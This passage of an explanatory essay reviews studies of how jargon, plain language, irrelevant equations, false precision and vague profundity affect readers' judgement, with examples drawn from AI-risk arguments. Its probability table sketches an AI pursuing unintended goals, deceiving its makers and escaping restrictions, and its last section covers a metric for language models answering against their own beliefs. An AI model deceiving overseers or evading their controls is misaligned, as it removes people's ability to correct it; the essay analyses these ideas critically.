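*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports further answers from the same 650 people, so it is not independent confirmation. Jargon made them identify less with the science community, and those who identified less reported less interest in science and less understanding of it. Hillary Shulman, who worked on both papers, said in the Ohio State News article *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* that defining the jargon doesn't help because readers already feel that the message isn't for them. She added that her group had found the same results on about 20 political and scientific topics.

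### The crushed-candy experiments

Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), noticed that the two groups of researchers had tested jargon differently. Those who found that jargon helps had mostly added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the result was. Those who found that it hurts had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete texts and asked how comprehensible the result was. Cruz and Lombrozo varied all of these factors in three experiments with about 730 people each.

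One of their topics was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The plain circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A second version added that "charged leptons" collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third version, about as long as the plain one, left out the crushing and attributed the light to the colliding leptons alone. Much of the jargon gives familiar things grander names, since electrons are charged leptons and light is an electromagnetic wave.

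The complete explanation described each step. Crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the electricity discharges, and the sugar or its surroundings can absorb that energy and give it off as visible light. Cruz and Lombrozo also wrote a partial explanation that included some of the mechanism. Each participant read one plain text, one with added jargon and one with replacement jargon, all on different topics, and rated each from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated rating of the plain version and how much jargon changed it.

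| Rating | Explanation | Plain version | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Satisfaction | Partial | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Satisfaction | Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility | Circular | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Comprehensibility | Partial | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Comprehensibility | Complete | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

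All the changes were statistically significant except the three of 0.10 or less. Jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying, and it made none more comprehensible. The paragraphs about self-driving cars described how the technology works, using jargon in place of plain words, so these results would predict a drop for them.

Longer explanations tend to get higher ratings, and the versions with added jargon were longer. But length can't be the whole reason jargon raised ratings, because the replacement versions of the circular explanations were no longer than the plain ones and still gained 0.40 points.

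Jargon also made people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. Complete explanations scored 1.59 points above circular ones in plain wording, but only 0.83 points above them with added jargon. Different people rated the two kinds, but Cruz and Lombrozo got much the same result when they compared both in a single experiment with 1,014 people. In that experiment, added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and had no detectable effect on complete ones. The complete explanations were rated near the middle of the scale, so their ratings had plenty of room to rise. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding neuroscience raised ratings of good and circular explanations about equally.

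### What readers presume about an unknown word

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice when a plain circular explanation leaves something out. If a circular explanation contains an authoritative term they don't know, they assume the term supplies what is missing. A complete explanation has no obvious gap to fill, so the term only makes it harder to read.

To test this, they asked the 1,014 participants how much each explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information a complete explanation would need. Jargon made explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this effect was larger for circular explanations than for complete ones. They then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. For circular explanations, about 0.48 points of the gain in satisfaction from jargon came through the change in perceived gaps, and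 0.37 points did not.

However, readers might have learned something from the terms. One explanation of why scented candles cause bladder cancer mentioned changes to "base excision repair", and even readers who had never heard of it could guess that the candles interfere with a repair process. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore rearranged the letters of the real terms into meaningless words. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis".

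The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying with the invented words. Perceived gaps mediated 0.32 points of the effect, and the remaining 0.10 points could have been chance. The total effect was about half that of real jargon, though the comparison is rough because the participants were different. Real terms may have had a larger effect because readers learned something from them, or just because they looked more believable.

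Another 1,012 people each rated an explanation written as an invented social media post, either with or without a made-up term such as "bensatonicity". The term raised satisfaction by about 0.29 points, and almost all of this effect was mediated by perceived gaps in the explanation. Everyone had first read two other posts, one with jargon and one without, so this wasn't quite the same as coming across a single post.

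One weakness of the mediation analysis is that people answered the questions about gaps and satisfaction together, and someone with a good general impression of an explanation would probably answer both favourably. Later experiments in the same paper provide better evidence. When people had to answer a question that exposed the gap, or write an explanation themselves, they were less satisfied with circular explanations containing jargon.

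These results are a problem for anyone who thinks that people like explanations because they are easy to read. On that view, replacing plain words with harder ones should always lower satisfaction. It did so for partial and complete explanations, but circular ones became 0.40 points more satisfying while their comprehensibility fell by 0.48. Ease of reading can account for the penalty that jargon carries in a good explanation. It can't account for the appeal of jargon in a bad one. (Cruz and Lombrozo measured comprehensibility and not ease itself, but Bullock and colleagues had already shown that jargon feels harder to process.)

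A simpler account, that jargon satisfies people because it makes the writer seem like an expert, is not enough on its own. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the writer seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, though the effect was larger for circular ones. Jargon raised satisfaction, however, only with the circular ones.

I doubt that the two accounts can be fully separated, though.

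A reader who assumes that an unknown word fills a gap must also assume that the writer knew what it meant. Signs of expertise may matter more to her when an explanation is circular, because she can't judge whether its steps are plausible and detailed enough, as she could with a complete one.

This evidence all comes from one research team and at most five topics, which the team chose because few people would know about them. Cruz and Lombrozo say they can't be confident that it generalises to all scientific content. There is some reason for caution, because Wilson and colleagues could not replicate a closely related effect, the appeal of irrelevant detail from a more basic science. However, Cruz and Lombrozo registered their plans in advance, used large samples and found the effect again in each new version of the experiment.

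### Is it reasonable to defer to the jargon?

*Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (Horizons, 2025) quotes Lombrozo's comment on social media that jargon "can support illusions of understanding". But she and Cruz also argue that readers can be satisfied by jargon they don't understand without being irrational. Someone who doesn't know what hydrolysis is can still expect that chemists do, and may treat the word as a placeholder for their understanding.

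Two findings support this defence. In the candy experiments, jargon made people more inclined to seek an expert's advice before deciding whether an explanation was true, so they seem to have known that they depended on someone else. Jargon also raised satisfaction only when the explanation gave readers little to judge, which is when it makes most sense to rely on a cue. Cruz and Lombrozo seem to have changed their minds about deference. Their earlier conference abstract, *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, lists it among the detrimental effects of jargon, while the 2025 paper calls it arguably beneficial.

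The defence is harder to apply to invented words such as "dryholysis", which no chemist understands. Readers could reply that most technical terms in scientific texts are real and that they had no reason to suspect these. That excuse gets weaker as fake or misused terms become more common, and it holds only if readers can't easily check the terms. Cruz and Lombrozo expect better informed or more sceptical people to respond differently.

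But the defence has problems even when the terms are real. Chemists understand hydrolysis, but that doesn't mean that hydrolysis is the missing cause or that the writer has used the term correctly. An explanation can mention charged leptons, which are real particles, and still fail to say why crushing candy should make them collide. A reader who defers to experts has reason to think that somebody could complete the explanation, but much less reason to be satisfied with it as written.

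Food waste in landfills does produce greenhouse gases and chemists know how, so a person in these experiments who trusted the term "dryholysis" was still right to believe that experts had an explanation. Readers of an essay that forecasts what AI systems will do can't assume that experts have one.

Much also depends on whether the reader looks the term up. She will learn something from looking up "hydrolysis", but she will find nothing for "dryholysis" and become suspicious. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants only reported that they would like expert advice, and nobody observed whether they would have sought it. Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that jargon may lead people to stop looking for information too early. An experiment on office communication, *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025), is consistent with this, as its title suggests,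 though an employee has more to lose by asking a colleague what a memo means than an anonymous volunteer has by asking for an explanation.

### The cost of plain language

Plain language also has a drawback, though it would seem to be the remedy if jargon hides gaps. People who read an easy account of a scientific question become more willing to rely on their own judgment of it, which researchers call the *easiness effect*.

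*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments in which laypeople read scientific arguments of varying difficulty. After reading easy arguments, they were more persuaded, more confident in their own evaluation, and less inclined to ask an expert for help with the decision.

Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues then used real articles in *When science becomes too easy*. Fradera (2017) describes the method in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. Seventy-three Germans imagined that a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and then read a published article on the question. Each person read two articles from popular outlets, such as the tabloid *Bild*, and two from sources for medical professionals, without knowing where any had appeared.

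Participants found both kinds of article credible, but after reading the popular ones they agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their judgments and felt less need to consult an expert. The researchers, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, suggest that simplified accounts make readers feel they already have a fairly complete picture. If so, simplification can make an explanation seem more complete than it is, perhaps because it leaves out so much that readers don't notice any gaps. Jargon can have the same effect by hiding gaps that readers would otherwise have noticed.

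Chemistry World, in *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*, objected to the small sample. The complaint is fair, although each person read both kinds of article, which makes a small sample more informative. A bigger problem is that tabloid and professional articles differ in many ways besides jargon. Professional articles keep more technical detail and may hedge more, so the experiment can't show that plain words caused the overconfidence.

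*A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reviews the later research. At least part of the easiness effect remained when researchers told readers that the source was not credible, the topic was complex or the claims were controversial. But in one study it appeared only when the claims agreed with what people already believed. Other studies have found the reverse, a *scientificness effect*, in which references and details of method make a text more credible.

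The same paper tested the effect on 179 German university students, who watched animated summaries of psychology papers either in plain language or in the words of the scientific abstract. On seven-point scales, students who got plain language rated the research as more credible (5.16 against 4.56) and felt more able to evaluate it (3.52 against 3.11). They were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information (3.14 against 2.92). Even with plain language, the students' average confidence was below the middle of the scale, so on average they were not convinced that they could do without experts.

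The largest recent test, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025), did not find the effect. Its 1,192 participants read a text with varying amounts of jargon. Avoiding jargon did not make readers overconfident or make the author seem less expert, but it did make the author seem more honest and better intentioned. The results may differ from earlier ones because Fick and colleagues varied the jargon, whereas the popular articles of 2017 also left out technical detail. Omitting complications may make readers overconfident much more than using ordinary words does.

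Researchers who study jargon and those who study easiness are partly describing the same behaviour but judging it differently. Bullock and colleagues consider it a success for science communication when readers resist a message less, while Scharrer and her colleagues see a risk in readers being more easily persuaded. Both can be right, depending on whether the message is true. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews a 2022 study in which easy versions of false but plausible claims persuaded people more than difficult versions did, even when a label warned that fact-checkers disputed the content. To find out whether plain language helps readers on balance, researchers would have to give people plain and technical versions of both true and false claims and count how often they judged each correctly.

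## Irrelevant mathematics and formal notation

Mathematics is harder for an outsider to check than jargon. An outsider can look up "hydrolysis", but the letters in an equation mean only what the author chose. Mathematics also has a reputation for rigour, so an equation might make a text seem more credible even when it contributes nothing.

### The nonsense math effect

Eriksson tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) after moving from pure mathematics to social science, where he suspected that some researchers included mathematics in their papers to look impressive. He recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, asking for people with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two well-regarded papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about whether fishers and turtle hunters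 in the Torres Strait share food so that others will feed them in lean times, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white Americans.

For each participant, one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end: "A mathematical model (TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf) is developed to describe sequential effects." Eriksson adapted this sentence from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

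Eriksson then subtracted each person's rating of the plain abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. The table gives the average difference by field, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from his averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
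| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall gain was about a fifth of a standard deviation of these differences, and it varied significantly between fields, as Eriksson had predicted. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not detectably raise or lower their ratings for the equation, although an equation with no connection to the research ought to lower them. Eriksson lists medicine among the fields without the effect, but the 16 people from medicine are too few to show that. Experience of reading research did not seem to help, since the gain was no smaller for people who had read over 100 reports than for those who had read 10 to 100.

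Eriksson did not test anyone's mathematical skill, and he acknowledges that something else about the groups could explain the difference between fields. He used only one equation and two abstracts. Participants reported their own qualifications online, and 88 percent held a master's as their highest degree, so the result may not apply to professional reviewers.

Besides symbols, the extra sentence added a claim that the researchers had developed a model, which would deserve some credit if it were true, and it made the abstract longer. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), evaluators gave reviews of scientific papers an average score of 3.73, but 4.29 when the experimenters had padded the reviews with useless material. Eriksson did not test an equally long sentence in plain words, so he could not separate the effect of the equation from the effects of length and of the claim. Both papers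 were good, so his experiment cannot show whether mathematics makes people worse at telling good research from bad.

Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying. Eriksson's abstracts had no gap like the one in a circular explanation, but the equation still raised their ratings. The results may differ because Eriksson asked about the quality of the research, and people may treat mathematics as a sign of the researchers' skill even when it doesn't help them understand anything. No other team appears to have published a replication, so the evidence for the effect comes from a single experiment.

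### Graphs and chemical formulas

In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that a trivial graph or formula could make people believe more strongly that a drug works. In their first experiment, 61 people read that a drug had cut the share of people catching colds from 87 to 47 percent, and some also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Asked whether the drug really reduced illness, 10 of the 31 people who had seen only the text said no, compared with 1 of the 29 who had seen the chart. In another experiment, as KPBS (2014) reported, people who saw the drug's chemical formula expected it to work for two hours longer. Tal extended the claim to courtrooms in *Looks Like Science, Must Be True* (The Jury Expert, 2015), although the experiments were about medication.

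By October 2018 Wansink had at least 14 retractions, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Food Science Researcher Brian Wansink Faces Two More Retractions* (2018). The paper on graphs and formulas had not been retracted as of March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018), and FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Blinded with science*, mentions no retraction. Tal told Discover that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of his datasets and found the same results. A reanalysis can catch mistakes in the original analysis, but it can't show whether new participants would respond the same way.

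Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four new experiments with 623 people in total. They suspected that the chart had persuaded people by helping them understand how well the drug worked, which would make the original result much less worrying. So they also asked participants to imagine 20 people who were going to catch a cold and estimate how many still would if they took the drug. With the original numbers, the best answer was 11.

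The chart did not persuade people. In the first experiment, 87 percent of those who saw it said the drug worked, compared with 90 percent of those who saw only the text. Much of Tal and Wansink's original effect had come from unusual scepticism in their text-only group, about a third of whom doubted the drug even though the text described it as effective. The next two experiments found no sign of persuasion either. In the fourth, which used Americans from the same online marketplace as Tal and Wansink's first experiment, people who saw the chart believed in the drug less. Across all four, the chart probably improved people's understanding of the numbers slightly.

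Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that to show that a chart biases people, researchers must also show that it doesn't inform them. They did not repeat the experiment that used a chemical formula, which is the closest to Eriksson's.

### Equations that put readers off

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations each paper had received by 2011. They estimated that each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28 percent fewer citations overall and 35 percent fewer from papers that did not themselves present theory. They found no such association for equations in an appendix.

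Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reanalysed the data and allowed the effect to vary by journal. In *The American Naturalist*, which tends to publish more theory, papers with more equations were cited more often. He pointed out that biologists may be less interested in theory than in experiments, and that citation counts can't distinguish this from a dislike of equations. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed the readers' lack of mathematics. The data therefore don't show that an author could gain readers by deleting equations.

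Equations could still impress people and put them off at the same time. Eriksson's participants only had to read and rate two short abstracts, whereas a biologist chooses which of many papers to read and build on. Likewise, a lay reader might think more highly of an essay on AI because it contains an equation, but skip the equation and miss any mistake in it.

### Mathiness

The economist Paul Romer introduced the term *mathiness* in 2015 to criticise some work on economic growth. Mathiness mixes words and symbols, as genuine mathematical theory does, but the links between them are loose. An author can then prove something about the symbols and let readers take it as a finding about the world.

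*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, applies the term "mathiness" to research on AI. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of its technical depth. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network during training. The paper includes a theorem about a simpler class of problems than Adam was meant for, and other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong. Adam still performed well in experiments, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss it because of the theorem.

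Notation can also make an argument easier to criticise. Suppose an essay claims that AI capability will grow according to the formula C(t) = C(0) × 2^(t/d), where t is the number of years from now and d is the number of years capability takes to double. Unlike a phrase such as "rapid growth", the formula makes clear that the essay assumes d never changes, so a reader can ask why progress would not slow down. But if the essay doesn't say what C measures, the formula hides a more basic assumption, that there is a single quantity to double. Researchers can measure C if it is the length of the longest task a system can complete, but if it is capability in general, "twice as capable" may have no definite meaning.

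### A product of five estimates

Many arguments about AI risk assign a probability to each of several steps and multiply them. Suppose an author thinks that control over AI will be lost only if all five events in the table happen. Each invented percentage is the probability of an event given that all the events above it have happened.

| Event | Moderate author | Sceptical author | Worried author |
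|---|---|---|---|
| A. A company builds a system more capable than people | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| B. The system pursues goals its makers did not intend | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| C. Its makers fail to notice in time | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| D. It gets past their restrictions | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| E. Nobody regains control | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| All five | 4% | 0.2% | 32% |

The authors all use the same formula:

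P(all five) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C) × P(E | A, B, C, D)

The vertical bar means "if", so P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. The formula is legitimate because it follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any five events. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the worried author or the sceptical one is right. To decide, a reader has to examine their estimates, which differ by no more than a factor of four at any step but produce answers that differ by a factor of about 180.

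She also has to ask how the events depend on each other. Suppose the moderate author estimated C, D and E separately, ignoring the conditions after the bars, and that a system with unintended goals is equally likely to be good or bad at deception. If it is good at deception, C, D and E have probabilities of 90, 70 and 90 percent. If it is bad at it, each has a probability of 10 percent. The averages are 50, 40 and 50 percent, the same as the author's estimates. But the chance of all three is about 28 percent, not the 10 percent that multiplying the averages gives, and the chance of all five rises from 4 percent to 11 percent. The events tend to occur together because a system that can hide its goals is also better at escaping. If an early failure instead made people more careful, the true figure could be lower than 4 percent. Writing out the bars shows the reader that she has to consider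 this dependence.

The number of steps also affects the result. Five steps at 80 percent each multiply to 33 percent, and ten multiply to 11 percent. An author who splits every step in two should raise each estimate to about 89 percent to keep the answer the same. If she leaves each at 80 percent, her estimate for the conclusion falls only because she has described the argument in more detail. The same questions about inputs apply to larger forecasts, such as the model behind the scenario *AI 2027*, though more inputs make it harder to find the ones that matter.

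### False precision

*False precision* means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. People often round when they are unsure, so someone who says a journey takes 23 minutes seems to have timed it, while someone who says "about 20" seems to be guessing. That inference is reasonable when the speaker chose how many digits to give, but not when a calculator produced them. If the moderate author lowered each of the five estimates by five percentage points, a calculator would show 2.39203125 percent. Raising each by five points would give about 6.4 percent. Few people could say whether their estimate of such an event should be 45 or 55 percent, so even "somewhere between 2 and 6 percent" would overstate how much the author knows.

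Some evidence suggests that numbers make claims more believable. KPBS mentions a Nielsen survey in which most people said they didn't believe the claims on food labels, but were more likely to believe claims backed by numbers. The survey does not show that a more precise number would have convinced them more, and people may be wrong about what persuades them.

Psychologists once used differential equations to argue that people flourish when the ratio of their positive to negative emotions exceeds 2.9013. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013) criticised this work and argued that anyone who applies such equations to a natural or social phenomenon must justify doing so with theory, evidence or both. Without that justification, the 2.9013 threshold has no support, even as an approximation.

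## Pseudo-profound bullshit and the appearance of depth

*Pseudo-profound bullshit* can impress people without equations or technical terms. It consists of grammatical sentences built to sound deep without a definite meaning, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which came from a website that strings words together at random. Readers would immediately see that the sentence was nonsense if its words were scrambled, but because it is grammatical, it looks as if somebody meant something by it.

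### Two definitions of bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit by the attitude of the person producing it. A liar tries to lead people away from what he believes is true, while a bullshitter wants to impress people and doesn't care whether what he says is true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defined bullshit by the text instead. According to *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit* (Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, 2020), Cohen considered a text bullshit if it is unclear and nobody can make it clear to a person who did not already find meaning in it.

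Frankfurt's and Cohen's definitions often classify the same text differently. Suppose a blogger writes that a chatbot has 300 million users because the number sounds impressive, without checking it. His sentence is clear and may be true, but it is bullshit by Frankfurt's definition. Suppose instead that a philosopher spends ten years on a treatise about "the self-withdrawal of presence", believes every word and cannot explain any of it, even to herself. She cares about the truth, so her treatise is bullshit only by Cohen's definition. A randomly generated sentence will usually meet both definitions.

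A reader can't rely on the claims in an essay whose writer is indifferent to truth, but she can still check them, whereas a text with no definite meaning gives her nothing to check.

### Rating random sentences

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, tested how people respond to such sentences in four studies. They took their material from two websites. One recombines words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a doctor who writes bestselling spiritual books, and the other draws on its author's list of profound-sounding words. Participants rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very").

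The second study added ten of Chopra's real tweets, which the researchers chose for their vagueness. People rated the tweets 2.77 on average and the generated sentences 2.46. The last two studies added motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", which make a point in plain words. The third also included mundane sentences, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". In the table, the vague sentences for studies 2 and 3 include Chopra's tweets.

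| Study | People | Vague sentences | Motivational quotations | Mundane sentences | Correlation of reasoning score with rating of vague sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | 2.60 | not tested | not tested | −0.28 |
| 2 | 187 | 2.56 | not tested | not tested | −0.34 |
| 3 | 114 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 1.44 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 232 | 2.29 | 3.13 | not tested | −0.21 |

The reasoning score comes from questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as one that invites the gambler's fallacy. People with higher scores rated the vague sentences as less profound, but the relationship was modest. The correlation was −0.33, so reasoning scores account for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings.

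The average ratings also make people look more receptive to the sentences than they are. Four of the five points on the scale indicate at least some profundity, and the instructions asked people to think about what each sentence might mean, which suggests that it means something. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may naturally assume that the sentences in a psychology study are meant to convey something.

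### Lenient readers and undiscerning readers

*Bullshit receptivity*, the average rating of the vague sentences, doesn't separate leniency from an inability to tell vague and meaningful sentences apart. Someone who rates the vague sentences 3 gets the same score whether she rates the motivational quotations 4 or 3.

Some participants gave generous ratings. In the third study, 22 people found even the mundane sentences somewhat profound, and they also rated the vague sentences higher than other people did. In both studies with quotations, people who rated the vague sentences highly tended to rate the quotations highly too, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.43.

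To measure discrimination, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the vague sentences from their rating of the quotations. The correlation between this difference and reasoning ability was 0.23 in the third study, but only 0.10 and not significant in the fourth. Weighting the two by sample size gives about 0.14 (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.25), so better reasoners probably discriminate slightly better. But in the fourth study they also rated the quotations lower, so part of their apparent resistance to bullshit is a general tendency to give lower ratings.

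The quotations aren't an ideal comparison, because someone could reasonably call the one about the rain a platitude. Evans and colleagues made a closer comparison using physics. They replaced the central words of real physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary, producing phrases such as "total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". About 900 Americans rated the truthfulness of these statements and ten real laws from 1 to 5. The real laws averaged 3.01 and the nonsense 2.75.

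People who rated the nonsense as more truthful tended to rate the real laws as more truthful too (a correlation of 0.62), which again suggests leniency. They also tended to find Pennycook's spiritual sentences more profound (0.60), although the two kinds of nonsense sound very different. Evans and colleagues had expected no correlation or a negative one. Adjusting for people's general habit of agreeing with survey questions made little difference to how the ratings correlated with other traits.

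That leniency isn't necessarily foolish. A participant who knows no physics and rates every statement a 3 may just mean that she can't judge them.

### Whether readers supply the meaning

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that a sentence can be profound to a reader even if a computer produced it. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for over a decade. She found it interesting and kept thinking about it after he told her where it came from. Dalton explained that in Buddhism "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He compared the sentence to a Zen koan, a riddle that is supposed to prompt insight without making literal sense. Another sentence, about a "high-frequency blossoming of interconnectedness", had no such effect on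 him.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, replied that a statement is bullshit because of how it was produced, whatever meaning readers find in it. They had expected people to find meaning in the sentences and wanted to know who would. They also noted that people had rated human-written quotations as more profound than the random sentences, so the two were not equally good sources of insight.

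They then reanalysed their second study. If careful thinkers were finding depth that others missed, reasoning scores should have correlated less negatively, or even positively, with ratings of the sentences that people found most profound. Dalton had not made this prediction, but the data contradicted it: the correlation was more negative for the five highest-rated sentences (−0.36) than for the five lowest-rated (−0.23).

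The reply does not show that high ratings are mistakes. Bullshit can be true by Frankfurt's definition, as Pennycook and colleagues say, so calling a sentence bullshit does not settle whether a person is wrong to find it profound. To count a high rating as a mistake, the researchers need something closer to Cohen's definition, under which the sentence has no definite meaning.

Dalton's example fits that definition quite well. To get an insight from the sentence, he had to read "phenomena" in a Buddhist sense, and a reader with a different background would have come up with something else. The insight may be real, but it comes from Buddhism and Dalton rather than from the sentence. An essay's reader can likewise turn a vague sentence into a good thought of her own without noticing, credit the essayist with it, and then trust him more on other points.

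People can also read specific meaning into vague claims about themselves. In 1949 Bertram Forer gave each of his psychology students the same 13 vague statements from an astrology book, presented as a personality sketch based on a test they had taken. Every student accepted at least eight of the statements, presumably by supplying the details that made them fit.

### Difficult sentences that mean something

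A reader who has learned to distrust sentences she can't understand may start rejecting good ones. One of the real laws in the physics experiment is that no "cyclic transformation" can have as its only final result the turning of heat from a source at a single temperature into work. That is hard to follow, but an engineer can explain it, whereas nobody can explain the statement about the stiff photon. The law means, for example, that a ship can't run its engines just by drawing heat from the sea, even though the sea contains plenty of heat.

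Philosophy has sentences that look even more like the output of a generator. W. V. Quine wrote in 1948 that to be is to be the value of a variable. In logic, a variable works much like the word "something" in "something is a prime number larger than a million". Quine proposed that accepting a theory commits people to the existence of whatever "something" must be able to stand for if the theory is to be true. Anyone who accepts the sentence about primes is committed to numbers, unless she can restate it without them. People who say that the average family has 1.8 children can easily restate the claim without mentioning an average family, so they aren't committed to a family with 1.8 children.

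Once explained, Quine's sentence has consequences, and people can disagree with it. Some philosophers hold that there are things that don't exist, such as Sherlock Holmes, and so deny that saying "there is something" always commits the speaker to its existence. Nobody could argue like this about the sentence on hidden meaning and abstract beauty, because nothing settles what it rules out.

A newcomer who read them on their own could probably explain neither Quine's sentence nor the random one, so her failure to paraphrase a sentence is weak evidence that it is meaningless. She learns more by checking whether people who say they understand it can explain it, and whether their explanations agree.

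### Obscurity from a trusted source

Readers often judge whether an obscure sentence is profound by who wrote it. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, points out that people usually treat obscurity as a flaw in writing, but that readers of intellectual gurus too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

Sperber explains this by the psychology of trust and interpretation. A reader who trusts an author assumes he has something worthwhile to say. If she can't find it, either he has expressed himself badly or the thought is beyond her, and the more she trusts him, the more likely she is to blame herself. She may even suppose that the thought is too deep to put plainly. Sperber argues that this can lead to runaway overappreciation across a whole population. For example, one reader's admiration could give the next a reason to trust the author, so his reputation grows although nobody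 has understood him.

Readers can reasonably trust an obscure passage if its author has earned their trust elsewhere. A physicist who has explained many things clearly and correctly deserves some patience when she writes a difficult page. If everything an author writes is obscure, readers have had no chance to find out whether he deserves their trust.

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested how much a statement's source affects its credibility. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two meaningless statements, one attributed to a scientist, with a photograph and a chalkboard, and the other to a spiritual guru, with a photograph and stars. On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible on average (95 percent interval 0.60 to 0.79). The scientist's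 statement was rated more credible in all 24 countries.

The researchers had expected religious people to find the guru more credible, but participants at all levels of religiosity found the scientist more credible. The gap shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation increase in religiosity, so it would disappear only at about 3.3 standard deviations above average.

About 76 percent of participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55 percent for the guru's. The median answer was the midpoint, which people may have chosen because they were unsure, and they had nothing to gain by being right. The high ratings may therefore not be a sign of gullibility. Hoogeveen and colleagues add that relying on the source can be rational when a person can't evaluate the claim.

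The experiment supports only half of the guru effect. It shows that a trusted source makes an obscure statement more credible, but because every statement was obscure, it can't show whether obscurity itself helped. To test that, researchers would have to attribute clear and obscure versions of the same claim to trusted and untrusted authors. If Sperber is right, obscurity should sometimes raise the trusted author's ratings. Hoogeveen and colleagues also mention a study in which adding a name such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama made pseudo-profound nonsense seem more profound, but that study also varied only the source. These results suggest that a celebrated computer scientist's name could make a vague passage in either of the two essays on AI risk more credible.

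### Indifference to truth in language models

Frankfurt's definition depends on the producer's attitude to truth, which is hard to observe in a person. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to measure something similar in language models. They ask a model multiple-choice questions and record the probability *p* that it assigns to a statement being true. They treat this as the model's internal belief, although critics deny that AI systems have beliefs in any meaningful sense. They then record whether the model's explicit answer presents the statement as true or false. Their *Bullshit Index* is

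BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average of *p* for the statements the model labels true, μ₀ is the average for those it labels false, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and q is the share of statements it labels true. The quantity r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its answers. The table gives invented results for four statements to which a model assigns probabilities of 90, 80, 20 and 10 percent.

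| Behaviour | Statements called true | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 90, 80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | 20, 10 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | 90, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Inclined to say "true" | 90, 80, 20 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

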